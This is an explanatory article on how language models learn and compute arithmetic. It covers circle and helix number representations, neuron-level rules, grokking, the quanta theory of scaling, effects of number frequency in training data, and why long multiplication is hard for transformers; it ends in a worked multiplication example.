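In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported that the vectors models use to represent number tokens contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 6, 16, 26 and 36, so it encodes the last digit.

A sine wave and a cosine wave of the same period together give a position on a circle. With period $T$, the number $n$ sits at the angle

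$$\theta = 360^\circ \times \frac{n}{T}$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized language models and proposed that they store numbers on a helix, which combines several such circles with a straight line. To add two numbers, the models add their angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The rule for adding angles needs only products and sums of the stored values:

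$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The table works through 36 + 59 on four circles.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it gives | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 | 72° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 | 36° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 | 3.6° |

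The circle with period 100 has a different point for each number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers are far apart on the smaller circles, but 95 and 85 are at the same point. Combining a large circle with small ones gives an answer with the right size and the right last digit.

According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B uses circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 to add, and it uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. In an example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

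The blog version of *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a test of whether the models use the helix. The researchers replaced the model's internal values for a number with values from a fitted helix, then measured how well the model still favoured the right answer. They repeated this with circles alone, a polynomial, and a general-purpose compression of the same values. The helix preserved the answer best and the circles alone came close, so most of the useful information is in the circles.

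### Many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues described the same kind of computation neuron by neuron. They plotted when each important neuron activated across all pairs of numbers up to 300, and found that most followed simple rules. Some activate when a number or the result lies in a certain range, some when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, and some when its digits fit a pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. A few activate when the two numbers are equal. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

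Each active neuron raises the logits of the answers that fit its rule, and the sum comes from their combined effect, not from any single neuron. For 36 + 59, one neuron might boost results between 80 and 110, a second odd results, and a third results ending in 5, so 85, 95 and 105 would get the largest total boost. A fourth neuron for results between 90 and 100 would put 95 ahead.

To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. The drop was partial because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

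The smaller Llama model got 97% of these additions right. The arithmetic problems it failed had more matching neurons on average than those it solved, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail on problems that too few rules covered. On the failed problems, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

### Where the accounts conflict

In all three accounts, the model computes several partial facts about the answer in parallel and combines them, instead of working through the digits from right to left. A neuron that responds to one position on the circle with period 10 will be active, for example, for every sum that ends in 5, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a digit-pattern rule. Their range rules play the same role as Anthropic's feature for sums near 92.

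Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree with Nikankin and colleagues about whether models add by a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose one algorithm that works for any pair of numbers in its range. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of memorised rules with no common plan, and consider the waves only part of the mechanism. They also point out that Zhou and colleagues studied models that had received extra training on arithmetic. The models' errors don't clearly favour either explanation, since an imprecise rotation and a weak set of rules would both get some sums wrong.

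The accounts also differ on how the model finds the last digit. In Anthropic's account, Claude looks up 6 and 9 in a memorised table. In the clock account, a model adds two angles instead. Both may be right, because they describe different models.

Waves in the number vectors are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network, after training both on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's number vectors had a stronger wave with period 10 than the transformer's, but a probe could not read the last digit from them better than chance. Numbers that share a last digit had the right average position but were so spread out that the groups overlapped. The substitution test with the helix avoids this problem because it checks what happens to the answer.

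All three accounts concern numbers that fit in one or two tokens. Longer sums need a carry from one token to the next, which *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies in models that add several numbers. The internal values that a model uses to produce a digit fall into ten clusters, one per digit, and each cluster divides further according to the incoming carry. Wrong answers tend to lie between clusters, so a model that makes these errors has learned the right arrangement but has not placed the sum precisely enough within it.

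### Number representations form gradually

Fu and colleagues also tracked the number vectors of a transformer with about 300 million parameters as it trained on ordinary web text. The strength of the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 and the accuracy of probes for the matching remainders both rose smoothly from the start.

The waves and the usable arrangement come from different properties of the text. The researchers retrained the model on altered versions of the same corpus and measured how well a probe could read a number's last digit. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

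| Change to the training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| none | 0.85 |
| the model never sees two numbers together | 0.45 |
| numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 0.29 |
| each number is a random draw from the overall frequencies | chance |

The waves were equally visible in all four versions, because they reflect only how often each number occurs. To group numbers by last digit, the model also needs to see the words and other numbers around them. When later trained on sums of six and nine digits, the unaltered model learned faster than the one with random numbers. A model can therefore make progress towards addition during pre-training without scoring any better on sums.

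Fu and colleagues probed the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for numbers' remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 and found kappas above 0.98. The smallest GPT-3 model, which is about the same size, got 2% of two-digit additions right. The two models had different training, but the comparison suggests that small models already store numbers in a suitable form and lack a reliable way to combine them.

The smooth curves describe the stored numbers, not the circuit that adds them. The best evidence about the circuit comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who repeated their analysis on checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B. The neurons that follow rules in the finished model came to follow them gradually. At each checkpoint, these neurons already supplied 79% of the rules' contribution on average, and switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The model does not seem to have started with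 a different method and later replaced it.

However, the analysis starts at step 23,000 of 143,000, after about 48 billion tokens, because that was the first checkpoint with good arithmetic. It shows steady growth after the model could do some sums, but not how the ability began. Even the fully trained model got only 30% of additions with numbers up to 300 right.

### Grokking

Du and colleagues compared their loss thresholds to grokking, which happens when a network trains repeatedly on a small set of examples. The network first memorises the examples. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises quickly from chance.

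The best-known analysis is by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the count starts again from 0 after 112. They found that the network placed the numbers on circles and added angles, the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. Knowing the circuit let them measure its contribution separately from that of the memorised answers. The circuit grew steadily while accuracy on new sums was still low, and accuracy jumped later, as the network lost the memorised answers. Fu and colleagues describe the structure in such networks as appearing abruptly, which fits the accuracy curve better than it fits these measurements.

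Grokking depends on conditions that language models rarely meet. Pre-training text is varied and models train on most of it only once, so there is no small fixed set of sums to memorise first. Fu and colleagues say this is why number representations formed smoothly in their models. They also trained transformers of the same size on addition alone, using two random seeds and two optimisers (the rules that turn errors into parameter changes), Muon and AdamW. These runs produced both smooth and sudden learning.

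When the numbers had up to nine digits, accuracy rose smoothly to near-perfect on both training and test sums in all four runs. When the numbers had up to three digits, with totals no larger than 999, the outcome depended on the run. With AdamW and one seed, accuracy reached 100% on the training sums and jumped on new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. With AdamW and the other seed, the model never mastered even the training sums, and accuracy on new ones stayed at chance.

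Fu and colleagues trace the difference in number representations to the tokens, each of which covers up to three digits. In a long sum, the model has to add groups of three digits and drop the thousands. For example, 734 + 512 is 1,246, so the model writes 246 and carries 1. A circle suits this arithmetic because the count starts again at 1,000. When totals went no higher than 999, nothing wrapped around, and the models did not learn the usual circles. In another test, with six-digit numbers, the circles appeared when tokens held three digits but not when they held six.

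The tokens may not explain the jump. The three-digit task has only about 500,000 different sums, and the models trained on each about 1,000 times, which are the conditions for grokking. Repetition seems the more likely cause, but the experiment changed the tokens and the amount of repetition at the same time.

### Learning the steps before getting the answers

Researchers can see most clearly whether a model has learned a procedure when it writes out its working. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, 2026) trained a small transformer with 86 million parameters on 90,000 solved problems in Indonesian, covering addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers of up to three digits. Each solution followed GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right. To add 36 and 59, one adds 3 and 5 to get 8, then 6 and 9 to get 15. The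 1 carries over and turns the 8 into a 9, and the 5 goes at the end, which gives 95.

Accuracy on 10,000 new problems rose from under 10% to about 60% in a middle phase of training, roughly steps 3,000 to 12,500, and finished above 80%. The loss fell steeply before this phase, while the model was learning the wording, and more slowly during it.

The researchers then checked whether the procedure was in place before accuracy rose. They prevented the model from attending to one earlier step of its own working and measured how much worse it predicted the next step. At checkpoints before the rise, hiding a step that the next one depended on already hurt its prediction more than hiding an irrelevant step. The model was using the right earlier results in the right places, but it often got the small sums wrong, and these errors carried through to the answer. During the middle phase the errors became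 rarer, and a probe read the right digit increasingly accurately from the model's last layers.

Every step of a solution must be right, just as every digit of a long sum must be, so a moderate fall in the error rate could produce a rise in accuracy this steep. With ten steps and independent errors, cutting the error rate per step from 25% to 5% would raise accuracy from 6% to 60%, and cutting it further to 2% would raise accuracy to 82%. The curve is also gradual partly because it combines four operations, and the model learned addition and subtraction first, then multiplication and finally division.

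This result comes from one small model whose training text spelled out the procedure in words. GPT-3 had to answer immediately, and had to learn a method mostly from text that didn't explain one. The result shows that a model can learn the structure of a calculation before it can calculate, but not that GPT-3 did so.

### Whether a late jump needs a sudden change inside

A score can rise late and steeply although nothing inside the model changes suddenly. This holds even when the answer is a single token, so that the model has no chain of steps to get right. Suppose the right answer competes with 99 others, all with equal logits, and its own logit is higher by a lead of $m$. Its probability is

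$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,e^{-m}}$$

If training adds small rules at a steady rate and each raises the lead a little, the lead might grow from 0 to 2, 4, 6 and 8. The probability of the right answer would then rise from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80% and 97%. The lead grows by the same amount at each step, but most of the gain in probability comes in the middle two steps. This may explain part of the abrupt rise in GPT-3's digit accuracy that exact-match scoring doesn't account for.

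Other parts of the circuit may still form suddenly. Attention heads have to copy both numbers to the right position before any neuron can add them, and Baherwani and colleagues found that attention patterns for copying tasks can change sharply from one checkpoint to the next. If the heads for addition form the same way, the model would gain access to the numbers quickly and then improve its rules slowly. This is a guess, but it would fit both the sudden changes in small copying tasks and the gradual growth of rules in Pythia. Van der Wal and colleagues' copies of Pythia have at most 410 million parameters, so they are probably too small to add well enough to test it. The original 6.9-billion-parameter model has checkpoints from before step 23,000, in which researchers could look for the heads that copy the numbers and the first rules that use them.

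## How often numbers appear in the training text, and when arithmetic is learned

Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its predictions of text, and very little text requires arithmetic to predict. OpenAI found only 17 of its 2,000 three-digit test sums in GPT-3's training text. If the same share holds for all million possible three-digit sums, about 8,500 of them appeared at least once. The training text contained hundreds of billions of tokens, so if each of those sums appeared only once, there was roughly one per several tens of millions of tokens. Getting them all wrong would barely raise a model's average loss.

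Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats, raising the probability of the right token from 0.7% to nearly 100%. The average loss falls by only 0.000005 nats, far too little to see on a loss curve. The visible fall comes from the thousands of other things the model learns around the same time. So when Du and colleagues found that models improve on word problems only below a loss of 2.2, the low loss may only have marked how far training had progressed. Inserting the missing skill into a weaker model would improve its score but hardly change its loss.

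### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of loss on this idea. They assume that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as adding, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which text calls on them follow a power law. Numbering the quanta from most to least used, the probability that a random token needs quantum $k$ is

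$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a token costs $b$ nats before the model has learned its quantum and $a$ nats afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

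The loss above the floor $a$ is a sum over the skills the model still lacks. It falls smoothly as $n$ grows, although the model learns each skill all at once.

The number of skills a model learns depends on its size and the amount of training text. If every skill takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for $N/C$ of them. If a model needs $\tau$ examples to learn a skill, a text of $D$ tokens supplies $D p_k$ examples of skill $k$, and the last skill it learns, skill $n$, satisfies $D p_n = \tau$. So $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and a skill ten times rarer needs ten times as much text.

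The table gives an example, using the size exponent and floor from the Chinchilla formula ($\alpha = 0.34$ and $a = 1.69$) and assuming that every skill saves 5 nats per use. The values are for illustration only.

| How often text uses the skill | Place in the order | Fall in loss from learning it | Loss when the model learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 67 | 0.005 | 2.68 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 380 | 0.0005 | 2.24 |
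| 1 token in 100,000 | 2,100 | 0.00005 | 2.00 |
| 1 token in 1 million | 12,000 | 0.000005 | 1.86 |
| 1 token in 10 million | 65,000 | 0.0000005 | 1.79 |

Between losses of 2.00 and 1.86, the model learns nearly 10,000 skills. Each lowers the loss so little that the loss curve looks smooth, but performance on a test that depends on one of these skills stays at chance until the model learns it. The model also learns the rare skills within a narrow range of losses just above the floor. This may help explain why performance on Du and colleagues' exam questions and word problems began to improve at about the same loss, even though they seem to need quite different skills.

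The theory also explains why scores on most tests have no flat stretch. TriviaQA draws on thousands of facts, some common and some rare, so a model learns a few more of them at every stage. Michaud and colleagues expect a sharp rise when a test depends on a single quantum, or on several that are learned close together. Arithmetic could be the second case, since the circuits that add consist of many small rules.

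### Evidence from a toy task and from Pythia

Michaud and colleagues built a task out of 500 subtasks to show that the mechanism can work. Each subtask is to compute the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100, the kind of puzzle that Baherwani and colleagues gave to small transformers. Extra bits in the input indicate which subtask applies. The most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

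In small networks with a single hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, and the drops came roughly in order of how frequent the subtasks were. The average loss over all subtasks fell along a smooth power law. Every subtask was equally hard, so only frequency could set the order. Tasks in language probably differ in difficulty too, so the order in which they are learned is unlikely to follow frequency as closely.

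Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens of held-out text. If a token depends on a single skill, its loss should drop once, at one model size. Some tokens showed this pattern, but on most the loss fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many skills, or quanta, each of which helps a little. They concede that an underlying smooth process might explain the results more simply, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one model of each size.

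They also tried to count the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. They computed how training on each token would change the model's parameters, then grouped tokens that would produce similar changes. One group consisted of text that continues a sequence of numbers. The theory implies that group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08, and they measured −1.24. The match is encouraging, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so a wide range of other exponents would also have matched.

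### Common and rare numbers

If models learn frequent skills first, they should do better on sums with common numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text, an English collection called the Pile, is also public, so they could count how often each number appears.

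They asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50, which gave 5,000 questions per operation. For each first number, they averaged the accuracy over all second numbers and over five random choices of solved examples. They then subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth of first numbers from the accuracy on the most common tenth. The table shows this gap in percentage points, along with a second version that ranks questions by how often the first number appears within five words of the right answer.

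| Operation | Solved examples in the prompt | Average accuracy (%) | Gap by first number | Gap by first number near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |

Given two solved examples, GPT-J was 77.6 percentage points more accurate at multiplication with the most common numbers than with the rarest, so its accuracy must have been at least 77.6% for the most common and at most 22.4% for the rarest. Even the rare numbers appear millions of times in the Pile. Multiplying by 23 is about as hard as multiplying by 24, but accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points.

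Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and caution is warranted because the most common numbers are probably small or round, which also makes them easy to multiply. For example, multiplying 37 by 10 only requires adding a zero. With 100 first numbers, the most common and least common groups each contain about ten, so a few easy numbers could account for much of the gap. The difference between 24 and 23 is harder to explain this way, although 24 has more factors and appears in more multiplication tables.

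Smaller public models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters were less accurate overall and were right mainly on problems with common numbers, as one would expect if a model learns arithmetic number by number, starting with the frequent ones.

### When the gap appears in training

Measurements on one finished model don't show which numbers it learned first. In the paper that introduced the *Pythia* models, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at several stages of training. For each checkpoint, they counted how often each number had appeared in the text read so far. All the models read the same text in the same order, so at any given step a number's count was the same for every model. The table shows the gap for multiplication with four solved examples in the prompt.

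| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

In the two larger models, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers grows throughout most of training. By the end, the 12-billion-parameter model gets at least three quarters of the products right for the most common numbers and at most a quarter for the rarest. In the two smaller models, the gap hardly grows. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the link between accuracy and frequency is an emergent property of larger models.

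The figures may also have a simpler explanation, since a model that gets nearly everything wrong can't show much of a gap between common and rare numbers. On addition, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did poorly on both, even with 16 solved examples and at the end of training. Frequency may affect these models as much as larger ones, but they may not have learned enough for the effect to show in their scores.

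Exposure alone can't explain the table, because the four models in each row were trained on the same text. The quanta model allows for this by limiting capacity, so a small language model reaches its limit before it learns the rarer skills, however much text it is trained on.

### Memorised products or a procedure

The link between frequency and accuracy fits a model that stores individual products better than one that has learned to multiply. Someone who knows the procedure should find multiplying by 23 about as easy as multiplying by 24. Razeghi and colleagues therefore question whether the models reason at all. They also point out that OpenAI's search for written sums would miss much simpler statistical patterns.

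Their test on units of time suggests that a model can apply a rule equally well to common and rare numbers when the rule is simple enough. To convert decades to years, GPT-J only had to add a zero to the end of the number. With two solved examples, it got 76.5% right, and its accuracy was 39 points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. With eight examples, it got 99.6% right and the gap disappeared. Converting hours to minutes requires multiplying by 60, and on that task GPT-J got only 42.8% right with 16 examples, with a gap of 80 points.

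By this standard, addition lies between the two. GPT-J got almost nine in ten sums right, and the accuracy gap between sums with common and rare first numbers was modest. But with 16 solved examples in the prompt, the gap nearly doubles, to 31 points, when numbers are ranked by how often they appear near the answer. This could mean that the model has memorized some sums, or that its rules fit the most common pairs of numbers more closely.

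Higher accuracy on common numbers doesn't show whether a model has memorised answers or learned a procedure. If a model adds with many small rules, as Nikankin and colleagues found, and each rule improves whenever a training example uses it, the model will have better rules for common numbers, and its results will look like partial memorisation. A model can also make errors on a rare number because it represents that number imprecisely, even though its rules are sound.

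Counting written sums also underestimates how often addition helps a model predict its training text. Anthropic found that Claude used the same feature to add two numbers and to predict the year of a journal volume. The frequency that matters in the quanta model is the total over all such uses, which nobody can work out by counting plus signs.

### Skills that are hard or depend on others

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum, or discrete skill, takes up the same number of parameters and needs the same number of examples. The parity experiments are evidence against this, because small transformers learned the version with three relevant bits but made almost no progress with eight. A model can therefore learn a common but difficult skill after a rarer, easier one. Frequency can also determine only the typical time at which a model learns a skill, since separate training runs of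 the same Pythia model learned to copy a string at quite different steps.

Skills may also build on each other. Addition needs both the attention heads that gather the numbers and the rules that combine them, so accuracy will stay near chance until the model has learned both. A skill that is often used in the text may therefore be learned late if it depends on a rare one. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a network of dependencies might describe learning better than a single ranked list.

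*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another and the number learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. In the quanta model, each skill takes a time proportional to $1/p_k$, so progress slows as the remaining skills get rarer. If loss above the floor falls with model size as $N^{-0.34}$, the quanta model predicts that it falls with training text as $D^{-0.25}$, because $0.34 / 1.34 = 0.25$, and the Domino model predicts $D^{-0.34}$. The exponent in the Chinchilla formula is $-0.28$, which is between the two predictions but closer to the quanta model's. According to *Physics of Skill Learning*, the quanta model usually underestimates the size of this exponent.

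This revision changes when a model learns a skill, but not the loss at which it does so. Loss depends on which skills a model has, so if the model still learns skills in order of frequency, a skill with a given frequency has the same loss threshold in both models.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) drops the assumption that model size and the amount of text limit a model independently. It combines the two limits in one formula for models trained on the same corpus several times. Repeating the corpus adds no new rare skills, so a larger model gains less when the corpus is small. The formula interpolates smoothly between the size-limited and text-limited extremes, but the quanta assumptions don't determine its exact shape.

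Other theories produce the same smooth loss curve from different assumptions. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls with more training text, using two measurements: how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The theory has no adjustable constants and no list of skills, and the paper reports that its predictions closely match models trained from scratch on short stories and on Wikipedia text. The post *neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses a theory borrowed from the physics of percolation to describe two possible structures in a dataset, discrete skills and a smooth function that a model approximates more and more closely. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence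 for separate skills, and the case for them has to rest on evidence about individual abilities.

### A corpus with more arithmetic

The clearest prediction of the quanta model for arithmetic concerns the training mix. A skill with frequency $p$ has a place in the order proportional to $p^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$. Putting this into the formula for the loss gives the threshold:

$$L_{\text{threshold}} - a \;\propto\; p^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

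If developers make arithmetic more common in the training text, $p$ rises and the model learns to add at a higher loss. In the illustrative table, a tenfold increase from one token in a million to one in 100,000 moves the loss threshold from 1.86 to 2.00. The model also needs only a tenth as much text to learn addition. The amount of text needed therefore changes much more than the loss threshold, so someone watching only the loss could easily miss the effect.

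The size of the shift depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.34$, a tenfold increase in frequency makes the gap between the loss and its floor 79% larger at the threshold. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, fitted to the whole loss without subtracting a floor, and with that value the gap is only 19% larger. Researchers would also have to measure every model's loss on the same ordinary text, because loss on a corpus full of sums differs from loss on ordinary text.

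The two OpenLLaMA versions that rose above chance on MMLU at different losses fit this prediction, as do Krajewski and colleagues' web-only models, which stayed at chance on mathematics. In both cases, though, the corpora differed in many ways besides the amount of arithmetic. Biderman and colleagues ran a more controlled test, though on pronouns rather than numbers, by retraining Pythia models on the last 7% of the text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The models' preference for stereotyped pronouns weakened at every size, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it reversed. Changing how often a word appears can therefore change a model's behaviour, even late in training.

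Models trained only on arithmetic are the extreme case. Lumbantobing and Situngkir's model got most of its problems right, although it is smaller than the smallest GPT-3 model, which failed almost every three-digit addition. The comparison is unequal because their model wrote out its working, but Fu and colleagues' small transformers also learned nine-digit addition when trained on sums alone. Small models evidently have enough capacity to learn addition. According to the quanta model, GPT-3's small models devoted that capacity to more useful skills.

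These models have no meaningful loss on ordinary text, so they can't be used to find the loss threshold. A direct test would train models of one size on corpora that differ only in their share of arithmetic, say 1, 3 and 10 times the usual amount, and record each model's loss on the same web text when its addition scores rise above chance. The quanta model predicts three different losses, with the highest for the model trained on the most arithmetic. If all three models started to add at the same loss, the rarity of arithmetic would not explain the low scores.

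## Multiplying long numbers

Small transformers trained only on products of four-digit numbers still get almost none of them right, so rarity in the training data cannot be the whole reason multiplication is hard for language models. General-purpose models of many sizes have also scored badly. Even the full-size GPT-3, which was perfect at two-digit addition, got only 29.2% of two-digit products right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4 and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 among the models that fail on four-digit products.

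### One product, digit by digit

In long multiplication, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other, and the products that belong to the same place are added in one column. The table shows this for 3,847 × 2,659 = 10,229,173.

| Place | Digit products in the column | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| units | 7×9 | 63 | 0 | 63 | 3 |
| tens | 4×9, 7×5 | 71 | 6 | 77 | 7 |
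| hundreds | 8×9, 4×5, 7×6 | 134 | 7 | 141 | 1 |
| thousands | 3×9, 8×5, 4×6, 7×2 | 105 | 14 | 119 | 9 |
| ten thousands | 3×5, 8×6, 4×2 | 71 | 11 | 82 | 2 |
| hundred thousands | 3×6, 8×2 | 34 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| millions | 3×2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| ten millions | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Number the places from 0 for the units, and write $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the digits of the two numbers. The total $t_k$ of column $k$ and the digit $c_k$ of the answer are then

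$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The 9 in the thousands place depends on four digit products in its own column and on six more through the carry. Together these involve all eight digits of the question. If the second number were 2,658 instead of 2,659, the answer would be 10,225,326, and all of its last four digits would be different.

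Addition is much more local than multiplication. The same change of one digit turns the sum of the two numbers from 6,506 into 6,505. The thousands digit of the sum depends only on 3, 2 and a carry of 0 or 1, and the neighbouring column alone determines that carry unless its two digits add up to exactly 9. Addition is even easier for a model that writes the units first, because the digit it has just written reveals the carry. The hundreds column of the sum contains 8 and 6, which make 14, and the written digit is 5, so a 1 must have been carried in. In the thousands column of the product, by contrast, the digit products add up to 105 and the written digit is 9. The carry into that column could have been 4, 14 or 24, so the model has to go back to the earlier columns to work out which.

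Carries are also larger in multiplication. They never exceed 1 when two numbers are added, but they can reach 17 when two-digit numbers are multiplied (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026, *Close enough?*) and 35 with four-digit numbers. The work grows faster too, since two ten-digit numbers have 10 pairs of digits to add but 100 to multiply. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a set of algebra tests for language models, uses multiplication for its questions on number size because of this quadratic growth.

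### Errors that accumulate

An early explanation of the failures was that small errors add up. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues considered a model that multiplies by the school method. The model gets each product of a long number and a single digit wrong with some fixed probability $\epsilon$, either by multiplying incorrectly or by picking the wrong digits, and then adds the products perfectly. They proved that the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 as the second number gets longer. Wrong products can still give the right total by luck, but this becomes about ten times less likely with each extra digit.

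The proof concerns a limit, so it implies little about accuracy at any particular length. If $\epsilon$ is 2%, a model gets about 92% of answers right when the second number has four digits and 36% when it has 50. A score of 1% on four-digit numbers would require an error rate of 68% on each intermediate product. Accumulated errors therefore explain a gradual decline with length, but a model that scores near zero on four-digit numbers must be failing at something more basic.

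### Where training gets stuck

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with the units written first. A network with two layers and four attention heads per layer, trained only on questions and answers, got about 1% of whole answers right. It did no better on its training examples, so it had not memorised them. A larger network, with 12 layers and eight heads per layer, did no better.

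Both networks got about 80% of digits right, with an average of 1.5 errors per eight-digit answer. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every digit, about 18% of whole answers would have been right. But the errors were concentrated in the middle digits. The networks learned the units, tens and leading digits almost immediately, and then the hundreds, while the loss on the other four digits levelled off and stayed there. Because loss is a continuous measure, exact-match scoring did not cause this plateau.

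The researchers compared the small network with an identical one that learned to multiply through implicit chain-of-thought, a training method from earlier work by Deng and colleagues. At first, each training example contained the full calculation between the question and the answer, including partial products and running sums. After every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the calculation, until only the question and the answer remained. This network got 100% of new problems right.

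Its attention patterns formed a tree. Each first-layer head attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at the current position. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, second-layer heads attended to the positions that held the products it needed. For the hundreds digit of 3,847 × 2,659, they would attend to the positions holding 8×9, 4×5 and 7×6, plus 4×9 and 7×5 for the carry.

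Bai and colleagues checked this by changing one digit of the question and measuring how much the logits for each answer digit moved. In the failing network, changes to the earlier digits had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer. They also trained probes to read the column totals $t_k$ from the second layer, and the probes were much more accurate in the successful network.

They then repaired the failing network without giving it any worked calculations. They added a second term to its training loss,

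$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } (z_k - t_k)^2$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $z_k$ is an estimate of the column total computed from the output of a second-layer head, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. The two-layer network now got 99% right. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, but ordinary training did not find the right attention pattern, much as Baherwani and colleagues found with parity. The repair is specific to multiplication, since somebody has to know which intermediate total the network should compute.

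It is less clear that larger models would get stuck this way. The 80,800 examples cover only a thousandth of the 81 million possible questions, and Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning. In *Math is hard*, Marcus quotes 85.16% on five-digit products for MathGLM, a model of the same size trained specially in arithmetic, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT.

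*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits are far apart only because people write numbers in a line. If the products of all digit pairs are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. However, the grid already pairs the digits, which the standard transformer failed to learn to do. The result therefore fits Bai and colleagues' diagnosis, and language models still have to read numbers in a line.

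### Writing out the steps

A model can avoid the hard prediction by writing down intermediate results. For 3,847 × 2,659 it could write:

| Step | Partial product | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 3,847 × 9 | 34,623 | 34,623 |
| 3,847 × 50 | 192,350 | 226,973 |
| 3,847 × 600 | 2,308,200 | 2,535,173 |
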